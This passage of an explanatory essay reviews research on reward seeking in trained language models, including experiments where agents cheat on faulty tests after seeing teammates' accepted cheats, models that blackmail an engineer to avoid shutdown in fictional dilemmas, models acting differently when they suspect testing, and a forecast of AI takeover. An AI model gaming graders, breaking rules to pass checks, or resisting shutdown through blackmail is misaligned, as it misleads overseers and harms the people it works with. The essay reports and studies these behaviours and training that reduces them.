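A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic is also useful across many environments and has nothing to do with reward seeking. The same is true of careful reading and debugging. Training on varied environments should therefore strengthen all general skills. Reward seeking gains an advantage over an honest attempt at the task only where the two earn different rewards, as happens with faulty graders, or where reward seeking is easier to learn.

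The argument from generality does not distinguish between kinds of reward seeker either. A model might want approval for its own sake, or seek it only to protect some other long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favor the first motive, which is simpler, because the extra reasoning about a long-term goal is never used during training and may weaken.

Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework in experiments with several reinforcement learning pipelines. Showing that the equations track traits correctly does not establish that a greater variety of environments produces reward seekers. A direct test would compare runs that use equal computation but different numbers of environments. The o3 experiment is not such a test, because all four checkpoints came from one run and the later ones had received more training.

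### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also start cheating without any change to its weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When a shared record of teammates' work included a cheat labeled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

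Telling agents how their code would be graded was enough to make more of them cheat, which bears on whether they seek reward. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. But agents also copied cheats labeled as rejected, so a teammate's code may influence them partly by showing them a method that works.

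The influence depended largely on whether the agent still had the earlier conversation in context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. These experiments measure influence during use and don't show what aims training had instilled in the models.

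### Training on reasons and character

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the most pessimistic interpretation of this kind of evidence in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia, he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The o3 experiment and the incidents in frontier models support this concern. His takeover forecast also depends on how capable models become and whether developers correct the problem in time, which these experiments do not measure.

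Other experiments suggest that developers can influence what a model learns to care about. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment.

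Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses alone reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that included ethical deliberation reduced it to 3%. Another dataset contained conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Its 3 million tokens worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test, even though the model had to apply what it learned from advising others to its own behaviour.

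Fictional stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Together they reduced misbehavior in the dilemmas to less than a third of its previous rate. Kutasov and colleagues then trained models with different amounts of this preparation by reinforcement learning, and the models that started out better aligned remained so throughout. This is encouraging, because character training would be of little use if later rewards erased it.

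Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, which describes intended behavior, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. They found that these documents can also determine what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications.

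At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried to reinforce good traits directly, using reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness or awareness of risk. Mixing a small share of this data into the usual training improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of reward hacking and deception. The trained model was harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning. This resistance is better evidence of a lasting change than the benchmark scores.

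Such scores don't resolve the original ambiguity, because a reward seeker that expects graders to value honesty would also score well. Nor do the low cheating rates of the newest models, such as the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Observations from real use help somewhat. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that models behave well only when they suspect a test, but it covers only one kind of behavior.

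In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalized well and others did not. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to models before and after character training could show whether the training makes their behavior depend less on what they expect the grader to reward, or only changes what they expect.
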